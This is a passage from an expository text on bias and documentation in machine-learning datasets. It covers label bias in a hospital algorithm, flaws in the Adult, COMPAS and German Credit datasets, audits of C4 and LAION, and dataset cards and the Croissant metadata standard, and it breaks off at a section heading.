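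In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, each to predict a different label. They trained all three in the same way on the same patients. About 12% of the records belonged to Black patients.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
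| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients. That would matter to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money, but evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs overall.

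Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the company and the researchers replaced the label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is stronger evidence than *Gender Shades* offers that fixing data makes a model fairer, because the developers changed only the label. However, Obermeyer and colleagues had not yet seen the new label in use, so they could measure its effect on the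 scores but not whether more Black patients got help.

A datasheet might not have prevented the problem, because the manufacturer and others in the industry already knew that the label was cost. A professional body had used cost to compare the ten leading algorithms. People lacked a comparison of costs between equally ill patients, which required health records as well as bills.

### The three most popular fairness datasets

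Much of the data that researchers use to test methods for making models fairer also comes from old records. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. The articles used more than 200 datasets, but three tables of personal records dominated, and over 100 datasets appeared only once.

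| Dataset | Articles using it | Origin of the records | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | US census survey, 1994 | Income above $50,000 |
| COMPAS | 81 | Courts and jails in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2016 | New arrest within two years |
| German Credit | 35 | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Loan repaid on time |

Early and influential papers used these datasets, and later researchers had good reason to do the same. All three include personal characteristics such as age, and their labels differ in frequency between groups. Researchers who use them can't be accused of inventing data to suit a method, and they can compare their results with earlier ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), for instance, acknowledges serious objections to COMPAS but still uses it, because the paper's method improves on an earlier one tested on the same data.

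### Re-arrest and re-offending

US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, matched them with later arrests and published the data. They found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as likely to re-offend much more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score predicted re-arrest about equally well for both groups. The dispute prompted much of the research on conflicting fairness measures.

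Both sides relied on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. Suppose 100 people leave jail in each of two districts and 40 in each commit another crime. If police catch 30 of the 40 in the first district and 15 in the second, the records show re-arrest rates of 30% and 15%. A model that predicted every re-arrest correctly would get a perfect test score, yet it would rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous.

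Ample evidence shows that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences. Some researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked whether this solves the problem, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, and the records gave the offender's race even when police made no arrest.

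Within a given state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Much of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of heavy policing may cooperate less with investigations.

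Label bias in arrest records can therefore run in opposite directions for different crimes. A label that covers every kind of arrest, like the main one in the COMPAS data, combines these biases, and no simple adjustment would remove them. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the police data they used can't be used to correct them either, partly because those data omit unreported crimes.

### An error in the COMPAS files

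In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) also found a plain mistake in ProPublica's data by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores. ProPublica's arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could be tracked for a full two years. ProPublica correctly dropped defendants scored after that date who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who did. As a result, everyone in the file scored after the cutoff had been arrested again.

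Barenstein removed the 998 people and recalculated the results.

| Measure | Group | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants with a new arrest | Everyone | 45% | 36% |
| | Black | 51% | 43% |
| | White | 39% | 30% |
| Share of those rated high-risk who had a new arrest | Everyone | 61% | 52% |
| | Black | 63% | 55% |
| | White | 59% | 49% |
| Share of those without a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated high-risk | Everyone | 32.3% | 32.3% |
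| | Black | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| | White | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The last measure, on which ProPublica based its main accusation, did not change, because it covers only people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had handled their records correctly. But anyone who used the file to study how often defendants re-offend, or what a high score means, got inflated figures. Northpointe used the same file to defend its product and also missed the mistake.

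Barenstein thinks the mistake may have limited practical importance, since Northpointe did not build COMPAS from this file. It matters more as evidence of how researchers treat a benchmark. Over three years, many had downloaded the file to test ideas about fairness, and Barenstein knew of nobody who had pointed out the problem, although a chart of dates was enough to reveal it.

Fabris and colleagues also note that the file doesn't clearly show whether defendants were in jail or free while they awaited trial, and that it lacks several risk factors that COMPAS considers. They add that it includes people's criminal histories along with details that make them trivially easy to identify.

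### The $50,000 line in Adult

The records behind the Adult dataset are better. Trained US Census Bureau interviewers collected them, respondents described themselves, and the bureau documented its survey well. The main weakness is what researchers train models to predict from the data.

The $50,000 threshold is arbitrary, and moving it changes how unfair a model appears. At $50,000, even a model that made no mistakes would have a 20-point gap in selection rate between men and women. Although women's actual earnings would be the same, the gap would almost disappear if the threshold were $1 million, which hardly anyone of either sex would pass, or $100, which nearly everyone would.

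In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a larger version of the Adult dataset from census sources, with incomes given as numbers so that researchers can set the threshold wherever they like. Fabris and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the accuracy and fairness of models trained on Adult depend heavily on the $50,000 threshold. A method that seems to remove a gap at that threshold may do much less at another.

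Ding and colleagues also built replacements for Adult from a newer census survey. These cover income, employment, health coverage, housing and travel to work, and researchers can compare states and years. The 2018 income table has 1,664,500 people. According to *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), the income table's standard version keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, although other thresholds are available. Because of inflation, the threshold is no longer the same in real terms.

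*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) drops the income threshold and has models predict the income itself. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) sets the threshold at the median income by default, then varies it to see how the results change.

Fabris and colleagues call the income task contrived because guessing someone's income from their job and education has little social use. Newer data and a better threshold do not change this. A bank, for example, can ask an applicant for a payslip. It is therefore hard to say who would benefit if a model made these guesses equally well for men and women.

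### The missing sex variable in German Credit

German Credit has a realistic task, since banks need to predict who will repay. Its 1,000 records describe people who received loans about half a century ago. The bank had already rejected other applicants, so the data cannot show whether it turned away people who would have repaid. Whoever assembled the dataset also included a larger share of bad loans than the bank had, to make the numbers of good and bad loans less uneven.

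Many researchers have used the dataset to measure unfairness between men and women, but it doesn't reliably record sex. One column combines sex with marital status, and the documentation for the popular version stated that each code in it applied to one sex only. The statistician Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that this was wrong, as Fabris and colleagues recount. One of the codes covers women who are married, separated or divorced, but also single men.

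Cleaning the data cannot separate the men from the women in that group. A researcher who follows the old documentation and reports a gap between the sexes is comparing two groups defined by a mixture of sex and marital status. A method that closes this gap might leave the real gap between men and women unchanged or widen it.

Grömping found other wrong codes too. The documentation had reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the German bank's borrowers appeared to be German. Unlike the error about sex, this one doesn't change a model's numerical results, because a model treats the codes as arbitrary symbols. It misleads only people who try to interpret the results. The dataset had been public since 1994, and anyone who looked at the percentages might have suspected a mistake.

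### Documentation that exists but goes unread

Grömping published a corrected dataset with a report in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used the sex variable from the old version. They distinguish the problem of facts about a dataset that nobody has written down, as with BookCorpus, from the problem of facts that are available but so scattered that the people who need them don't come across them. A new datasheet helps with the first problem, but can add to the second if it is published in yet another place.

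They responded by collecting what was known about the datasets. They wrote full datasheets and nutrition labels for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and short descriptions of more than 200 others. They also contacted people who had made or knew the datasets, and 79 replied. The collected documentation made it easier to see that all three of these popular datasets had serious faults, and it gave researchers a list of alternatives.

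Researchers did not find most of these faults through documentation alone. Barenstein plotted dates, and Ding and colleagues reconstructed a census file. In German Credit, the error came from the original documentation. Fabris and colleagues could include the faults in their datasheets because other researchers had already audited the data.

### How much the choice of dataset matters

Heavy use of three flawed datasets would do limited damage if fairness methods worked about equally well on all datasets. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Bias Begins with Data*, using FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares them consistently. They combined the datasets with characteristics such as sex, race and age to get 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary model for comparison on each case, five times with different random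 splits of the data, for 5,440 models in all.

Some methods alter the training data, and others change how the model learns. One adjusts the finished model's decisions by setting a different cutoff score for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed with equal opportunity. The methods often changed a fairness or accuracy score by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to matter. When a method did reduce unfairness, accuracy often fell.

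No method was best in every case, and the rankings varied considerably. On the three popular datasets, three of the seven methods never came first on either of two fairness measures, so a researcher who tested only on those datasets might have dismissed them. Each of the three came first at least once in the full collection. This is partly because more datasets give every method more chances to come first, but it also happened in a set of just five openly licensed datasets. Simson and colleagues chose those five because the methods performed so differently on them, so the result shows what a narrow choice of datasets can miss rather than what is typical.

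They also looked for properties of a dataset that predict whether a method will work. One that mattered for all the methods was how accurately a model could guess people's group from their other features. Ceccon and colleagues use the same test to find proxies. Dataset makers could calculate and publish this figure, which would help developers choose a method more than the datasheet's standard questions do.

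FairGround contains 44 datasets, but 18 of them come from only four sources: one version of Adult, three of COMPAS, four of German Credit and ten tables from Ding and colleagues' replacement data. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, so the corpus probably understates how much results would differ across the world.

Some apparent unfairness also comes from chance in training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained many models on COMPAS and combined their predictions. The gap in false alarm rates between groups shrank to 1.8 to 3 percentage points, far less than many papers report. The gap varied widely among individual models, so a paper that compares only a few may credit a fairness method with a difference that arose by chance.

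Researchers have taken up the replacement for Adult, and *Adult Census Dataset*, a page in the documentation of the popular fairness toolkit Fairlearn, points users to it. But Simson and colleagues report that studies still commonly rely on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, years after the datasets' faults became public.

### Good scores on the wrong labels

Testing on more datasets protects researchers from an unlucky choice of dataset, but doesn't help if the labels measure the wrong thing. On COMPAS, a method can give Black and white defendants equal true positive rates for re-arrest. As Fabris and colleagues point out, it may still be unfair when judged by actual crimes, which are what a court cares about. Similarly, if researchers had turned the hospital's bills into a benchmark, the hospital algorithm would have passed a test of whether its scores meant the same thing for both races,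 even though it overlooked sicker Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues could expose that bias because they had a second measure of what the hospital cared about. Where no such measure exists, one option is to use well-designed simulations, in which researchers know the true answer because they created it. Fabris and colleagues take this suggestion from earlier critics of COMPAS. Experiments that deliberately add label bias to data rely on the same reasoning. A simulation can show whether a method would work despite a given bias in arrest records, but it cannot show how large that bias is in Broward County, because nobody has a record of the crimes there that police never learned of.

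## LAION and C4, datasets scraped from the web

Tables like Adult and COMPAS are small enough for one person to check, and a chart of dates was enough to expose the error in ProPublica's file. Developers train language models and image generators on datasets too large for anyone to look through. C4, a collection of English web text, has about 365 million pages, which would take almost 700 years to read nonstop at one page a minute. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion captioned images, and glancing at each for one second would take about 185 years.

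The makers of a web-scraped dataset can easily say how they collected it, who paid for it and which licence applies. But they don't know what is in it, so to answer a datasheet's questions about composition, they have to draw samples or run error-prone software over the whole collection. For C4 and LAION, outsiders did most of this work, usually after developers had trained models on the data.

### From Common Crawl to C4

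Both collections start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A recent snapshot covers around 3 billion pages, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). Most of the text is menus, error messages and duplicates, which are useless for teaching a model English.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google researchers cleaned C4, which they made to train their language model T5. They took the snapshot from April 2019 and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with placeholder text, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. Where the same three sentences appeared more than once, they kept one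 copy. They also dropped any page that language detection software was less than 99% sure was English, and any page containing even one word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words".

The researchers released programs for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) provided some of the first documentation of the dataset. They also put a copy online, along with two less filtered versions.

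| Version | Pages | Words and punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

Dodge and colleagues argue that documentation of web data should cover where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific journals are also among the 25 largest sources. More than a tenth of the patents come from offices that require a language other than English, so up to that share is machine-translated, sometimes from old paper documents that scanning software had misread.

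They also sampled 175,000 web addresses and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote, because website owners may rent servers abroad. Better figures would be hard to get, since web pages seldom identify their authors in any detail.

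C4 also contains parts of benchmarks. If the answers to a test are in the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches to the reference answers in five test sets that require a model to write a text, such as a summary. They found between 1.9% and 24.9% of the answers, depending on the test set. In another benchmark, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, 53.6% of the sentences were in C4. This overlap is less serious because the sentences came from Wikipedia and did not have the correct answers attached.

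Dodge and colleagues then looked for a link between C4 and the behaviour of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5. They gave it 294,000 questions that each compared people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. These results are consistent with the model learning its bias from the text, but Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show cause and effect.

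### What the word list deleted

The list of banned words was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene searches. Using it to filter whole pages removed about 30 million of them. Based on the figures in the table, the deleted pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks each, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained. A single banned word was enough to delete a page, so long pages were more likely to be deleted, whatever their subject.

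Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the deleted pages and used software to group them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 deleted pages containing the words "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages inoffensive, including some about same-sex marriage.

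They also estimated each page's dialect with software trained on tweets and US census data.

| Estimated dialect | Pages deleted by the word list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Filtering with C4's blocklist was meant to clean the data, but it made them less representative by removing pages in African American English almost seven times as often as pages in White-aligned English. Like the labels for toxic tweets, the blocklist was applied without regard to who was speaking.

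Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 arose before the list was applied, through what people publish online, what Common Crawl copies and perhaps the other filters. If the list removed 42% of the pages in that dialect and the rest make up 0.07% of C4, the dialect's share was only about 0.11% before this step. The dialect software may also miss African American English in web pages, which read differently from tweets.

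Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web data. They expect models trained on C4 to work worse for the people whose writing the list removed. They did not test this, which would require training one model with the deleted pages and one without.

### Images that match their captions

OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 400 million image-caption pairs that it kept private. LAION, a nonprofit network of volunteers, wanted to let outside researchers study such models. It first released a public dataset of the same size, which Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe in *LAION-400M*, and then the much larger LAION-5B.

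LAION's software searched Common Crawl for images with alt-text, a description that website owners add for blind visitors and search engines. It downloaded the images and discarded very small files and very short descriptions. This left about 50 billion pairs of images and descriptions, but in far too many of them the description was unrelated to the image.

LAION filtered its image-caption pairs with CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers *u* and a caption into a list *v*. LAION then calculated their cosine similarity, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26, which removed about 90% of the pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains that DataComp, a similar project, also filters with CLIP and removes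 images and text that other classifiers flag as toxic or explicit.

A CLIP filter can remove a picture with an accurate caption if CLIP doesn't recognise what the picture shows. Gaps in the private data OpenAI used to train CLIP can therefore become gaps in LAION's public data. LAION acknowledges in its datasheet, published in *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, that filtering with CLIP may amplify biases already in CLIP and on the web.

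The datasheet also acknowledges that the data include racist and sexually explicit material and that nobody notified the people in the pictures, and it states that models trained on the data as they stand should never go into products. But it answers the question of whether the sample is representative only by stating that the images come from Common Crawl. It lists the CLIP filter under data collection rather than preprocessing, where it states that LAION only removed some images for safety. LAION also did not save the raw data, so outsiders can't compare the 10% it kept with the 90% it rejected, as Dodge and colleagues could with C4.

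The warning about products had little visible effect. The LAION-5B paper cites the image generator Stable Diffusion as evidence that the dataset is useful. Stability AI, one of the dataset's two sponsors, helped release that model to the public. Stable Diffusion's developers selected subsets of the data, but mainly for resolution and attractiveness.

### Hateful captions

LAION-5B was more than ten times the size of LAION-400M, and many researchers assumed that more data would make up for bad data. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing the captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. They then used a classifier to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted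 and aggressive language, and flagged those that scored above 0.5.

The flagged share rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, a relative increase of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious figure of 12%, which compares the top of the first share's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. In a dataset of 2.32 billion captions, 0.344% is about 8 million captions.

The comparison doesn't establish that size was to blame. LAION required a similarity score of at least 0.3 for the smaller dataset but only 0.28 for the larger one, which Birhane and colleagues name as a possible explanation. They also suspect that LAION drew on worse parts of Common Crawl to reach its target. Since LAION publishes every pair's similarity score, someone could apply the stricter threshold to both datasets and repeat the count.

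The classifier is another weak point. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.9 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether that headline is hateful or merely partisan. Nobody had checked how well the classifier handles different varieties of English, and classifiers of this kind often misjudge African American English. Birhane and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with other classifiers.

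A test of LAION's safety tags, which software assigned from the images alone, found that about 0.24% of the image-text pairs tagged as safe still had captions that were probably hateful. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the picture was innocuous. Filtering on both the image and the text would catch more of these pairs.

### Faces labelled "criminal"

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether a larger dataset also changes the models trained on it. They compared 14 publicly available versions of CLIP, some trained on LAION-400M and some on LAION-2B, using photographs of 597 people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and kept a neutral expression. For each face, the model chose the best match from eight labels: human being, animal,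 gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

The table shows how often three types of model classified men as "criminal", first when trained on the smaller dataset and then when trained on the larger. The first two types have about 150 million parameters each, and the third has about 428 million.

| Model type | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
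| ViT-B-16 | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

With more data, the largest model chose "criminal" far more often and the two smaller ones chose it less often. An earlier version of the research, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, tested only one type of model and concluded that bias grew with the dataset. Testing more types showed that whether bias grows with the dataset depends on the model.

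In ViT-B-32, the rate fell for all four groups of men, but the fairness gap between Black and white men widened from 10 percentage points to 46. The gap also widened in ViT-L-14, from 4 points to 16, but narrowed slightly in ViT-B-16, from 26 to 23.

The rise in the largest model is also less dramatic than it looks, because "criminal" became more common for Black men by about as much as "suspicious person" became less common. White women fared much worse with more data, as the share of them labelled "human being" fell by 56 points.

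Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels or wording would allow "trivially flipping the results". The models also differed in training details, such as the number of passes through the data. Only one of the eight labels is acceptable, so the results show which associations a model has learned, not how often a real product would call someone a criminal. The results still give good reason to doubt that bias disappears once a dataset is large enough.

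### Withdrawal and newer audits

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Models trained on the original remained in circulation, and one of the Stanford researchers called for their withdrawal too.

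The cleaning targeted illegal images and was not meant to change who appears in the dataset. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (*Unmasking LAION-5B*, 2026) examined 79,902 faces from the cleaned version with two programs that guess age, gender and race. Both programs classified 50% to 60% of the faces as white and most as aged 20 to 39. Women were overrepresented among the young and men among the middle-aged and old. Angry faces were more often male and happy ones more often female. The multilingual part of the dataset was only slightly more diverse than the English part.

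Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but that covers only sampling error. One program classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and the other classified more than 70% as male. Errors in the measuring software are therefore a much bigger problem than sample size. One of the programs is also less accurate at recognising race in people who aren't white (75%) than in white people (94%).

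In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost all of LAION-400M rather than a sample. Their software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify. They trained its gender and race classifiers on pictures that several existing models had labelled the same way, then compared the results with the judgements of two people on 648 images. For race, the software agreed with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). This result reflects the subjectivity of the task as much as the quality of the software.

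About 42% of the people looked male and 35% female, and the rest were unclear or mixed. Crime-related words appeared in the captions of images of men 57% more often than men's share of the dataset would predict. The excess was 51% for people who looked Black and 206% for people who looked Middle Eastern, while the words appeared 22% less often than expected for white and East Asian people. These figures don't show how often the text calls someone a criminal, because a caption that mentions a crime may describe a victim or a police officer, but a model that learns only which words and faces appear together may not make that distinction.

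Girrbach and colleagues also measured how closely bias in the data matches bias in models. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women in the images whose captions contained each word. They measured how strongly CLIP models trained on the dataset associated each word with women. They also used Stable Diffusion to generate images for each word and counted the women in them.

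A straight line through the data predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in bias between words in CLIP, depending on the test images, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. If most people captioned "sailor" in the dataset are men, the models will probably treat sailors as men. This correlation is the best evidence from LAION that a model's bias follows its data, but the researchers did not test for causation by changing the data and retraining a model. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. Removing the imbalance might leave some bias, since roughly a third of the variation has other causes, such as indirect associations between words or the training method.

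### Languages and regions

Developers usually train a language model on web text first and then on smaller datasets that teach it to follow instructions or answer questions. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, traces where these smaller datasets come from. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered 1,858 text datasets. Its second, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Websites that host datasets often leave out the original source, so the researchers traced each dataset by hand through papers and code repositories.

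The datasets include 608 languages and come from organisations in 67 countries, but organisations in North America and Europe produced 93% of the text and more than 60% of the hours of speech and video. Those in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2% of each. Longpre and colleagues measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language or country has an equal share and approaches 1 if a single one has everything. It has stayed above 0.7 and has not improved significantly since 2013. Developers keep adding languages, but data in the dominant ones grow at least as fast.

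These figures describe who made the datasets, and the makers may differ from the people the data represent. A university in California, for example, can build a good Swahili dataset. But the makers choose the topics, categories and annotators, and critical data studies treats those choices as a separate source of bias.

Tracing the sources also revealed legal restrictions that a developer would miss by reading only the licence on the finished dataset. By volume, only 21% of the text has a licence that forbids commercial use, but 99.8% derives from at least one source with such a restriction. This is often because a company's language model generated part of the text, and the company's terms forbid using that output to build a competitor.

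### The case for open data

LAION received far more criticism than companies that released nothing about their data, although the companies' datasets may be just as bad. Schuhmann and colleagues argued from the start that publishing the dataset would let others inspect and improve it, and the later audits support this argument. Dodge and colleagues could count what the word list had deleted only because they could rebuild the less filtered versions of C4. The Stanford researchers needed the links LAION had published to be able to report illegal images.

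Outsiders can still test a model trained on a closed dataset. OpenAI's own tests of the original CLIP found that it gave about 14% of Black faces a non-human label, such as "animal" or "gorilla". But nobody outside the company can check whether the captions in CLIP's 400 million training pairs explain this result, and the training data disclosure laws in California and the European Union do not require companies to hand over the data itself. Birhane and colleagues add that a company's audit of its own data is less credible than an independent one.

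Releasing a dataset openly carries risks. Anyone can use LAION to build face recognition software, a danger noted in its datasheet, and for almost two years anyone could follow its links to illegal images. Open datasets can also be expensive to audit. LAION-2B alone takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues could not afford to download and examine all of it. They would like regulators and funders to provide computing power for independent auditors.

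Even an open dataset can become harder to check over time. LAION distributes links to images, not the images, so auditors can no longer download an image once its owner takes it down. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that had about 91% of LAION-400M. For their 2026 audit, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could retrieve only 46% of the images they tried to download.

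## Dataset cards on Hugging Face and the Croissant metadata standard

Outside auditors examined LAION and C4 because many developers used them. Most datasets are described only by their uploaders, usually in a dataset card, the short description shown with a dataset on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The datasheet for BookCorpus took months of investigation, but writing a card is a routine chore, and uploaders tend to write down what they already know.

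### Cards on Hugging Face in March 2023

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. The site now has more than 500,000 public datasets, so their figures are out of date, but they show what uploaders wrote when nobody required documentation.

About 58% of the datasets had a card file, but nearly half of these files were empty, so 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text. Those datasets drew 95.0% of all downloads. This doesn't show that a card attracts users, because the makers of a popular dataset also have more reason to write one.

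Hugging Face's dataset card template has five sections: a description of the dataset, its structure, how it was created, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the licence. The section on considerations covers social impact, biases and other limitations. Of the datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

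In the top 100 cards, the description took up 36.2% of the text and the structure 33.6%, while the section on social impact, biases and limits took up 2.1%. Some later papers misreport this last figure as a completion rate. For example, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated documentation, states that people complete these sections less than 2% of the time. At least 86 of the top 100 cards had something in the section, but it was short compared with the rest of the card.

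Some of what people did write was useful. One card warned that women made up less than half of the speakers in most of a speech dataset's languages, and another that selecting posts by keyword had narrowed what a dataset covered. Other warnings were too vague to help, such as one to expect "errors, omissions and inconsistencies". Yang and colleagues searched for the template's exact headings, so they would have missed a discussion of bias under a different heading.

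### How Croissant works

A dataset card is written for people, and software cannot reliably find a particular fact in it. Croissant, a metadata standard for machine learning datasets developed through the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each fact a named field. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines use to interpret web pages. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes Croissant's four layers.

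Croissant's first layer describes the dataset as a whole, including its name, makers and licence. The second lists the files and their formats. The third describes how the files fit together as records, such as which columns a table has and whether each holds text, numbers or dates. The fourth specifies how software should use the records in machine learning, including which column is the label and which rows are for testing.

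An extension to Croissant adds the Responsible AI fields, which cover collection, annotation, known biases, limits and intended use. Their designers drew on earlier question lists, including datasheets and data statements. The table shows a shortened record for an invented dataset of skin photographs.

| Part of the record | Invented entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | "Clinic Skin Photos", with its makers and licence | The uploader |
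| Files | An archive of 12,000 images and a table | The platform |
| Records | Each row has an image, an age (whole number) and a diagnosis (text) | The platform |
| Machine learning use | The diagnosis is the label; 9,000 rows are for training and 3,000 for testing | The platform if the files make this clear, otherwise a person |
| Collection | Two private clinics in Oslo took the photographs from 2019 to 2021 | A person |
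| Annotation | One dermatologist labelled each photograph, without a biopsy | A person |
| Known biases | Very few patients have dark skin | A person |
| Limits and intended use | For research on image quality, not for diagnosis | A person |

Hugging Face and similar platforms generate the parts of the metadata that they can work out from the files. For example, a program can calculate that the ages run from 18 to 59, but it cannot determine that the clinics sent older patients to a hospital or that the dermatologist worked without biopsies. A reader would need to know about the lack of biopsies to suspect label bias.

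Even the parts that software can infer are sometimes wrong. Al Attrach and colleagues found that platforms mistook identification numbers for text and produced empty descriptions for some heart recordings and satellite images. The platforms also require the data to be uploaded first, which is a problem for hospitals that are not allowed to upload patient records. Al Attrach and colleagues built a program, Croissant Baker, that runs on the data owner's computer instead. It described a hospital database with 886 million rows in about half a minute or less, depending on the version, whereas writing a record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes. It includes Responsible AI fields only if the user supplies them.

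Croissant was released in 2024, and Arda and colleagues report that more than 700,000 datasets now have metadata in the format. Most of that growth came from platforms that create the files automatically, with no effort from the datasets' makers, so the total gives almost no indication of how many makers have described a bias.

Most of the Responsible AI fields also contain ordinary prose. A program can collect the "known biases" entry from thousands of records, which would be laborious with dataset cards, but someone still has to read the entries and judge whether they matter for a particular model.

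### The NeurIPS requirement

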